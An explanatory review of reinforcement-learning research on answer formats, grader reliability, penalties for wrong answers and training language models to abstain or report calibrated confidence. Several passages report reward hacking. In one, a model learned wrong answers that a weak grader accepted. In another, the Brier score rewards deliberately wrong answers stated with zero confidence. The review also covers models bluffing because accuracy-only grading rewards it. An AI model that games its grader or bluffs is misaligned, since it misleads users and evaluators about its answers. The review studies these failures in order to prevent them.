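Many developers keep multiple-choice questions out of reinforcement learning because they expect models to guess. Experiments on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters mostly support this choice. Training on open-ended answers improved open-ended results more than training on options did, with little or no loss on multiple-choice tests. But the benefit depends on reliable grading, and few of the experiments changed only the answer format.

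### What developers do with multiple-choice questions

The developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its reinforcement learning. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) explains that some hard problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can earn a reward after incorrect reasoning. To find such problems among the remaining questions, the developers had a model guess each answer up to eight times without writing any reasoning, and dropped the question if any guess was right.

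This filter alone would catch most multiple-choice questions, since eight blind guesses usually include the right option. It is less effective on open-ended questions whose answers are easy to narrow down. A question with 30 equally plausible answers would get past it about three quarters of the time.

ByteDance converted its multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing, according to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). It also altered mathematics problems so that the answers were integers where possible. A language model then compared each answer with the reference. The first version of this grader was right on 82.7% of 456 difficult answers, and a version that reasoned before deciding was right on 99.3%. The developers had picked answers that the first version judged inconsistently, so the difference on typical answers is probably much smaller.

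*UloRL* (2025), which describes training with very long responses, gives the same reason for converting multiple-choice and true/false questions to short answers. *FEVO* (2025), on language models for finance, mentions the further advantage that one multiple-choice question can yield several open-ended ones, each built around a different option.

Other developers kept the options. *VL-Rethinker* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, reordered the options to create more training questions. For each model, the developers selected questions that it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. This removes questions too hard to learn from, but a model that can't solve a four-option question will still guess the right answer at least once 90% of the time. Nemotron-Cascade 2 was also trained on many multiple-choice questions.

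### The same questions with and without options

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, directly tested converting multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. They estimate that only 49% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44% of MMMU, a test with college-level questions about images, can be answered without the options. Their method, ReVeL, therefore converts different kinds of question in different ways instead of simply deleting the options from all of them.

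1. A program picks out the questions with numerical answers. A language model sorts the others into those with a short, predictable answer (such as a name or date), those that need a short sentence, and those that depend on their options.
2. A language model rewrites each question. It adds the unit and format for a numerical answer, and lists accepted variants of a short one, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke". An unfinished sentence about what Goya was doing while painting a picture becomes a question about Goya's profession at the time. If a question depends on its options, the model turns them into statements to be marked true or false.
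3. A program grades every type except the short sentences, which go to a language model.

On four tests, a program could grade between 72% and 96% of the converted questions. Liu and colleagues checked 600 responses and found that this mixed grading was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% when a language model graded everything. The mixed grading also accepted fewer wrong answers, 0.3% instead of 2%.

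The true/false lists aren't really open-ended, since the model still sees every option. If it marks each of five statements at random, it gets the whole list right 3% of the time. But if it has learned that exactly one statement is true, its chance of guessing correctly rises to 20%, the same as in the original question. These lists make up half of the converted questions in EMMA, a test of scientific reasoning about images, and between 13% and 20% in the other three tests.

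Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images. They took 5,000 multiple-choice questions from one collection and trained each model on either the original or the converted version. In two further runs, they added questions from the same collection that had been open-ended from the start. The table shows average accuracy on the four tests.

| Training questions | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open-ended | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open-ended |
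|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| With options | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| With options, plus open-ended questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Converted | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Converted, plus open-ended questions | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

Training with options improved multiple-choice scores but lowered open-ended ones, by almost four points for the larger model, while training on the converted questions improved both. Liu and colleagues report that training on the converted questions raised open-ended scores by an average of about six points over the untrained models. The gain over training with options was larger, at 8.3 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger one. On multiple-choice tests, the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

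Some of the open-ended gain may come from familiarity with the format. The same method produced the converted training questions and the open-ended tests, so only the models trained on converted questions had practised the tests' answer formats, such as lists of true/false judgments. This would matter most on EMMA, where the smaller model scored 18.6% after training on converted questions and 3.1% after training with options. But without EMMA, training on converted questions still leads by about 6 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

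The larger model's results also suggest an easier remedy, which is to add ordinary open-ended questions to the multiple-choice ones. This brought its open-ended score back up from 24.7% to 29.5% without lowering its multiple-choice score. However, that run used more questions, so the extra material may also have helped.

Liu and colleagues also converted 15,000 questions from a second collection and used them in separate runs. The open-ended averages were 29.0% and 32.4%, close to those from the first 5,000 questions. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on the first collection, though tripling the number of questions brought no clear gain.

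Models that Liu and colleagues had not trained also scored much lower on the converted tests. GPT-5 scored 79.2% on MMMU with options and 59.5% on the converted version. If all the questions had four options, blind guessing would account for about half of this drop of almost 20 points, because a model that solves 59.5% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score about 70%.

The reverse change, from open-ended answers to options, had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues added five wrong options to each question in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-4.1's score rose from 44% to 68%. Blind guessing on the questions it had missed would have raised its score only to 53%.

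### Different answer formats on the same subjects

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for open-ended training, including on multiple-choice tests. The researchers, from Meta and two universities, created the Principia Collection, about 249,000 synthetic problems in graduate-level mathematics and physics. Each answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function. Such answers are almost impossible to guess, but the same answer can be written in many ways.

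GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the problems and then answered each one eight times. The researchers used an answer as the reference if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers of the models being trained, so those models may have learned some of its mistakes.

To compare formats, Aggarwal and colleagues also generated about 300,000 questions with numerical answers and 350,000 multiple-choice questions with four, six or ten options, all covering the same list of subjects. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each set separately. The answers in PrincipiaBench, their own test, are the same kinds of mathematical expression as those in the Principia Collection. The AIME column gives the average over the 2024 and 2025 contests.

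| Answers in training | PrincipiaBench | AIME | SuperGPQA (multiple choice) | GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Mathematical expressions | 29.7% | 23.3% | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| Numbers | 27.3% | 25.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Options | 25.0% | 18.8% | 34.7% | 29.3% |

The model trained on options scored lowest of the trained models on every test, including the multiple-choice ones. After correction for guessing, it scored only 6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 25% for the models trained on expressions or numbers. If matching the training format to the test format were decisive, the model trained on options should have scored highest on the multiple-choice tests.

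Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the options encouraged shortcuts. In one example, the much larger Qwen3-235B solved a problem about symmetry groups by working backwards from the ten options. Without the options, it made a false assumption and got the answer wrong. Training on options rewards working backwards whenever it leads to the right letter.

Weak distractors could have had the same effect. A language model wrote these questions, and Chandak and colleagues had found that options written by language models can reveal a lot about the answer. Learning to recognise the style of GPT-OSS-120B's distractors would not help a model on GPQA Diamond, where human experts wrote the options.

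The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the three sets contain different questions on the same subjects. The multiple-choice questions may have been easier or had more errors in their answer keys, since fewer of them were filtered out. This could help explain why options did so much worse here than in other work. Liu and colleagues trained on the same questions with and without options and found almost no difference on multiple-choice tests. Guo and colleagues found that training with carefully improved distractors beat converting the questions to short answers, though four of their five tests were multiple choice.

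The gains over the untrained model are also partly misleading. That model scored 18.1% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, probably because it often failed to give a letter that the grading program could find. Learning to give one could have added about seven points without any improvement in reasoning. This can't explain the difference between the trained models, though, because the model trained on options had the most practice at giving a letter.

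Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode is a better test of transfer because it had already been trained to reason and answer. Training on the Principia Collection raised its score from 53.7% to 57.5% on GPQA Diamond and from 58.9% to 63.8% on SuperGPQA. Training on open-ended answers can therefore help with multiple choice even when the model has little left to learn about the format. But Polaris-4B, which other developers trained from the same model on different data, scored 57.3% on GPQA Diamond and 62.2% on SuperGPQA, so much of the gain may come from further reinforcement learning in general.

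### Combining formats

Developers usually have data in several formats, and Aggarwal and colleagues compared two ways to combine them. The first is to train one model on all the data. The second, called merging, is to train a separate model on each format and average the models' parameters. The scores below are averages over all their tests.

| Formats combined | Trained together | Merged |
|---|---|---|
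| Expressions and numbers | 29.9% | 33.2% |
| Expressions, numbers and options | 28.4% | 32.0% |

Merging models trained on different answer formats worked better than training one model on those formats together. Merging the models trained on expressions and numbers gave a better average than any single format, but adding the options format lowered the average with either method. All of these results come from one base model, so combining formats might work differently with another.

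### Open-ended training depends on the grader

The mathematical expressions in the Principia Collection are much harder to grade than letters or numbers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three graders, on the Principia Collection and on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems whose answers are mostly numbers. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across all the tests.

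| Grader used in training | Average after DeepScaleR | Average after Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Small language model trained to grade (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of grader made little difference for numerical answers. For mathematical expressions, training with the small grader left the model worse than before, and the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Yet this grader had agreed with people on 83% of 168 difficult cases.

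According to Rad and colleagues' theory, random grading errors at a rate like that should only have slowed learning. The collapse suggests that the grader's errors were systematic and that the model learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted. Multiple-choice questions are much safer in this respect, because a wrong option earns a reward only if the answer key is wrong.

Numerical answers seem to be a good compromise for small models. Training on them worked almost as well as training on expressions, averaging 31.2% against 31.8%, and a simple program can grade them. Most of the advantage over multiple choice therefore seems to come from removing the options rather than from asking for complicated answers. ByteDance's preference for integers is consistent with this result.

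Even without options, a model can guess a candidate answer and check whether it fits the problem instead of deriving it, as *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this gets more reward than giving up and as much as a full derivation. The paper conjectures that training with such rewards encourages this guessing and that penalising bad methods would discourage it, but both ideas still need to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

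### Yes/no questions and open-ended forecasts

Forecasting is a natural use for yes/no questions, because most questions on prediction markets have this form ("Will this candidate win the election?"). But lucky guesses are a particular problem here, because unlikely events happen and sound reasoning often leads to the wrong answer too. If careful forecasts are right 70% of the time and coin flips 50%, their expected rewards differ by only 0.2.

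In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore had language models write open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The answers were usually names or places. A second model checked the questions and removed hints, and a small language model graded the forecasts by comparing them with the reported outcome.

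The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-8B to find out whether the format mattered: one on 20,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, one on 20,000 open-ended questions written from *Forbes* articles, and one on 10,000 of each. They tested the models on 207 open-ended questions written from *Guardian* articles and on yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

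Open-ended training raised accuracy on the 207 open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%. The gain is only about six questions, and each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Chandak and colleagues also used a score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. A model that never expresses any confidence scores 0.

| Training questions | Score on open-ended forecasts | Did yes/no forecasts improve? |
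|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.009 | |
| Yes/no only | 0.004 | Yes |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 | No |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Yes |

Training on yes/no questions barely improved the model's open-ended forecasts, but the model needed that training to improve on yes/no questions. Training on a mixture of both formats gave most of the open-ended gain and the best overall balance. In Aggarwal and colleagues' results, by contrast, open-ended training was better even for multiple choice. One possible reason for the difference is that a yes/no forecast mainly requires a good probability for a stated event, while an open-ended forecast also requires thinking of the event.

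We can't attribute these differences to format alone, because the two training sets came from different sources and cover different events. Chandak and colleagues note that Manifold has many questions about its users' personal lives. The yes/no questions also spanned five years. The *Forbes* questions were much closer to the open-ended test, which the researchers had also made from news articles by nearly the same method. A fairer experiment would ask about the same events in both formats, for example "Who will become prime minister?" and "Will this person become prime minister?".

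For their final model, Chandak and colleagues used about 52,000 open-ended questions and only 2,000 yes/no questions. They kept the two kinds in separate batches, which they found crucial for good results on yes/no forecasts. The same open-ended data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a later test by 25 percentage points. (They also rewarded well-judged confidence, not just right answers.)

### Turning open-ended tasks into choices

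Some tasks, such as writing a good story, have no reference answer to compare a response with, and a program can't check the response's quality. Developers usually train on such tasks with a reward model that scores each response, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. A choice between two options may give more reliable rewards for these tasks, even though blind guessing succeeds half the time.

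In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu turned open-ended tasks into two-option questions. They started with about 20,000 requests, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response from existing data. The model in training saw each request with its two responses in random order, reasoned about them, and chose the one it judged better. It earned a reward of 1 if its choice matched the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

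Training only on these choices made the model's responses much shorter. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on a small number of ordinary requests, using a reward model to score its responses. They gave these scores a tenth of the weight of the choice rewards.

They compared the method with training on a reward model alone, using the same number of training examples and the same computing power for both. The table shows averages over seven tests of writing, conversation and following instructions.

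| Model | Before training | Reward model | Choices and some reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first model's gain of 3.3 points is less general than it looks. The tests use different scales, and almost half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. The two methods also mostly used different requests, and when both used requests from the same source, the gain was 1.8 points.

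The preference data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to make the preferred responses more probable than the rejected ones, without asking it to choose between them. Its average rose only from 32.7 to 33.8. Judging two responses may teach the model to reason about what makes one better, but the two experiments differed in training method as well as task.

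Zhang and colleagues compared multiple choice with a reward model that had no reference answer. Their results therefore don't contradict the case against multiple choice in mathematics or science, where a program or a language model can check an open-ended answer against a reference. The benefit may also be limited to models that already reason at length. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model in the study that doesn't, gained just half a point, and its AlpacaEval score was lower than after training with the reward model alone.

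## Can guessing be made unprofitable by deducting marks for wrong answers?

A deduction for wrong answers can make guessing worthless on average if the test-taker is also free to leave a question blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so it earns on average

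1/k − L(k − 1)/k.

The expected gain from a blind guess is zero when L = 1/(k − 1), which is a full point on a true/false question, a third of a point with four options and a ninth with ten. The corrected score uses the same arithmetic after the test, but here the examiner announces the deduction beforehand so that test-takers can decide whether a guess is worth the risk.

The classic penalty cancels the average gain only from blind guesses, so partial knowledge still helps, as it does with the corrected score. Someone who rules out one of four options and guesses among the other three gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a point. A language model that finds clues in the options can gain marks in the same way.

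### Penalties in human exams

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list several large exams that penalise wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE. The American SAT, AP and GRE exams used to do this but have stopped.

A weakness of such penalties is that the score also depends on a student's willingness to guess. Suppose two students can each rule out exactly one option on each of 36 four-option questions. The one who guesses on all of them gains four points on average, while the one who leaves them blank gains none, although both know the same amount. Blind guessing can also make sense for a student who is just short of the pass mark. It gains nothing on average, but over 36 questions the result typically varies by about 3.5 points in either direction. Without a deduction, everyone should answer every question,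 so willingness to guess matters less.

Another remedy is to let students show partial knowledge. *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* (Danvy and Rasmussen, 2016) describes a method by Frandsen and Schwartzbach in which students may tick several options although only one is right. If a student ticks *a* of the *k* options, the score is log(*k*/*a*) when the right one is among them and −(*a*/(*k* − *a*)) · log(*k*/*a*) when it isn't. The table gives the scores for four options, scaled so that a single right tick earns 1.

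| Options ticked | Right option included | Right option missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | |

Random ticking earns zero on average in every row. A student who has ruled out one option can admit uncertainty by ticking the other three, which earns a guaranteed 0.21 points, while guessing one of them earns only 0.11 on average.

Danvy used this format for a decade in a first-year university course. On one three-option example question, only 4 of the 98 students who answered ticked two options, but most knew the answer and had no reason to hedge. Danvy and Rasmussen also cite other researchers who found the format too complex for widespread use.

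### Setting a confidence threshold

An examiner who wants to discourage informed guesses as well needs a larger deduction. From here on, p stands for the probability that a particular answer is right. Giving that answer earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than a blank earns if p is above L/(1 + L). This is the confidence threshold, t. To set a threshold of t, the examiner deducts

L = t/(1 − t).

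The classic penalty sets the threshold t at 1/k. With four options that is 25%, which a test-taker exceeds by ruling out one wrong option and guessing among the other three.

| Threshold t | Deduction | Blind guess among four options | Guess between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.5 | −4 |

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer.

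Large deductions increase the harm from marking errors. At a threshold of 90%, a test-taker whose right answer is rejected ends up ten points worse off, because it misses the one point it should have earned and has nine deducted. This matters for open-ended answers, since rule-based grading programs often reject right answers written in an unexpected form.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards bluffing

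Most tests of language models deduct nothing for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores zero.

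Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but under right-or-wrong grading, guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular evaluations, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

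Besides grading, they identify a cause in training itself. They show that a model can produce errors even after training on error-free text, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Deducting marks for wrong answers can't teach the model those birthdays, but it can make admitting ignorance score better than guessing.

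Kalai and colleagues propose adding the threshold to the instructions of existing tests. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" costs nothing. Their examples include a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which is a misprint, since the formula gives 3. (A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

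They prefer adding this to the main tests over creating more hallucination tests, which developers could ignore in favour of better-known ones. They also argue that developers will agree more easily on a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, than on a hidden one. If the penalty is hidden, either a model that often abstains or one that usually guesses can score higher, depending on the size of the penalty. If the threshold is stated, a model that follows the instructions could do best at every threshold.

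### Testing the proposal

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the paper, tests this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce hallucination, a model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the average score per question without this method and then with it.

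| Model | No deduction | Hidden deduction of 1 | Stated deduction of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about the ranking would reject it. When wrong answers lost 1 mark, the method raised every score, whether or not the model was told about the deduction. Most of the incentive to adopt the method therefore comes from the deduction itself rather than from telling the model about it. Even without the method, all four models scored higher when they were told about the deduction.

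The researchers also report that the method helps when the stated deduction is zero. But abstaining makes no sense under that rule, so they replaced the method with one that picks the better of the two answers. The result therefore doesn't show that abstaining leaves accuracy unharmed.

The models didn't reliably follow a stated threshold. They abstained more often as it rose, but with deductions of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

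A second comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, when the instructions didn't mention scoring, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones, while GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% and 20.8% and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate, but deducting more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the instructions said that blanks earned nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and was right 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than o4-mini. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been justified.

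### Objections to stated thresholds

The journal version acknowledges that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and still guess in ordinary conversation. Hiding the deductions from the model is closer to normal use, but the examiner then has to decide how serious each error is, and the model has to infer this without being told. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift.

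Scoring answers only as right, wrong or blank also leaves out much of what a careful speaker would say. Someone who doesn't know an exact birthday may know that it is in autumn, and a longer answer can be partly right. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a test that allows "I don't know" is still better than one that doesn't.

Penalty scores also combine how much a model knows with how well it judges its own knowledge. At a threshold of 75%, a model that never answers scores zero, and so does one that answers everything and is right 75% of the time. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions would distinguish such models, as the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini shows.

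The experiment shows that penalties change which method scores higher. It doesn't show whether developers would respond by training models differently, which is a larger uncertainty. Training experiments can test whether a model learns from such a rule, and they have had mixed success.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and a blank, a model can give an answer together with a probability q that it is right. Damani and colleagues proposed a training reward for this in 2025, which pays 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The average reward is

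p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)².

The model's average score is highest when the confidence it reports, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and that score is p². A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports either 100% or 20%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

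Damani and colleagues' reward is twice the average mark an answer would earn across all confidence thresholds from 0 to 100%. The answer counts as a blank at thresholds above q. At each lower threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is the earlier penalty scheme multiplied by 1 − t. The average is therefore q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one.

A reward for honest confidence alone would encourage deliberately wrong answers. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, gives −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average if it states that confidence honestly, but it can earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence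 Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues' reward prevents it by adding 1 point for a right answer.

Tan and colleagues tested how heavily the confidence part of the score can count. If it counts double, an answer with honestly stated confidence earns p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model should give up on such questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows its accuracy after training.

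| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and confidence | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with confidence counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence only (Brier score) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With double weight, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. But the results varied between datasets. On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9%, barely below the 32.3% reached by rewarding only right answers, although the theory predicts that the model would give up on many of them. The theory therefore shows which rewards a model could exploit, but not whether it will learn to.

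Models rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident in most of the experiments. Damani and colleagues' reward mostly brought stated confidence closer to accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on most datasets.

### Training models to abstain

A deduction has no effect under GRPO if the model always answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so the exact values cancel out when the group contains only two different rewards. A single right answer in a group gets the same advantage whether a wrong answer earns 0, −1/3 or −9. A penalty can discourage guessing only if the model sometimes abstains during training.

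*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When its developers rewarded only right answers, the model almost stopped abstaining during training, but with the three-way reward it continued to abstain. In groups that contained both abstentions and at least one right answer, abstention became rarer, so the model wasn't just learning to decline everything.

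Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the same scheme but let the developer choose the deduction. They suggest 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%. They trained a separate model for each deduction because they doubted one model could serve every level of risk.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had failed because the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the deduction in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Only groups that also contain right answers preserve it, and these were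 rare.

They therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the deduction grows without limit as t approaches 100%, so without that division, questions with high thresholds could dominate training. To limit this, they multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. The factor shrinks the rewards at high thresholds but doesn't affect whether answering has a positive expected reward.

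He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with thresholds up to 90%. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, although its accuracy was still below 90% at the highest setting. When they restored the division, the model again failed to respond to the threshold, which supports their explanation. Setting b to 1 from the start also failed, so the large early deductions seem to have been important.

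Training with thresholds had little effect on accuracy when the instructions required an answer to every question. The smaller model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, and the larger one got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%.

The method was much less effective when the models lacked the facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the smaller model got fewer than 5% of the answers right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it scored an average of −0.11 per question over thresholds from 0 to 90%. This was better than the −0.21 it scored after ordinary training but worse than the zero it would have scored by never answering. The larger model scored −0.13. On GPQA, where the options make guessing easy, the smaller model scored about zero and the larger one 0.11.

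He and colleagues also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' method, to which they added a rule that turned an answer into an abstention if its stated confidence was below the threshold. Over all questions, Damani and colleagues' method had the higher average score with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214), and He and colleagues' method had the higher average with the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). One practical difference is that the model trained to state its confidence did so only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user couldn't make it more cautious by raising the threshold from 71% to 79%.

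### When a model stops trying

Penalties can also prevent a model from learning to solve hard questions. Suppose its attempts at a question are right 10% of the time and the deduction is 1. Answering then scores −0.8 on average, so the model learns to abstain. Once it abstains in all eight attempts, every reward is zero and the question contributes nothing to the GRPO update. If the model had kept answering, there would have been a 57% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, which training could have reinforced.

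How much harm the penalty does by discouraging exploration (trying answers that will probably fail) depends on the answer format. With four options, many of the rare right answers found this way would have been lucky, so reinforcing them is of limited value. Most of those found with open-ended answers would have come from real solutions. The penalty therefore does the most harm with open-ended answers, where protection against luck is least needed.

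Even without a fixed threshold, a confidence reward can have a similar effect. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards when training Qwen3-8B to make open-ended forecasts. Rewarding only accuracy made the model so overconfident that its confidence score was negative, whereas always stating zero confidence would have scored zero. The second reward, from Damani and colleagues, made the model's stated confidence more accurate, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples.

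That reward favours right answers, so in theory the model should always try, though the incentive is tiny on hard questions. A forecast with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 on average if the model states its confidence honestly, while "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. Even when the forecast is right, the reward is only about 0.1, so training does little to reinforce it. This may also explain why the same reward did not cause this damage in most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, where the questions were generally easier.

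Chandak and colleagues' third reward added a full point for a right answer. The forecast with a 5% chance of being right now earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. Stating its true confidence still earns the model the most on average, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The share of samples answered "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Accuracy was higher than with either of the other rewards, and the confidence score was as good as with the second.

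This model guesses more often, but it states low confidence in its guesses. Chandak and colleagues suggest that after training, any answer with a stated confidence below 10% be replaced with "I do not know". The model can then explore during training without users seeing every guess. Its confidence also became more accurate on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, although it had trained on forecasts.

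The extra point also rewards lucky guesses again. This matters little for open-ended forecasts, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, but a coin flip on a yes/no question would earn the point half the time. For their final model, Chandak and colleagues added the point only on open-ended questions and used the confidence score alone on yes/no questions.

He and colleagues kept their models attempting answers in another way, by setting the threshold to zero for about 10% of the training examples, so that a wrong answer carried no penalty. Schumann and Riezler's method, which discounts rewards that were probably earned by luck, avoids the problem because it never rewards a model for abstaining, but it also doesn't teach the model to say when it doesn't know.
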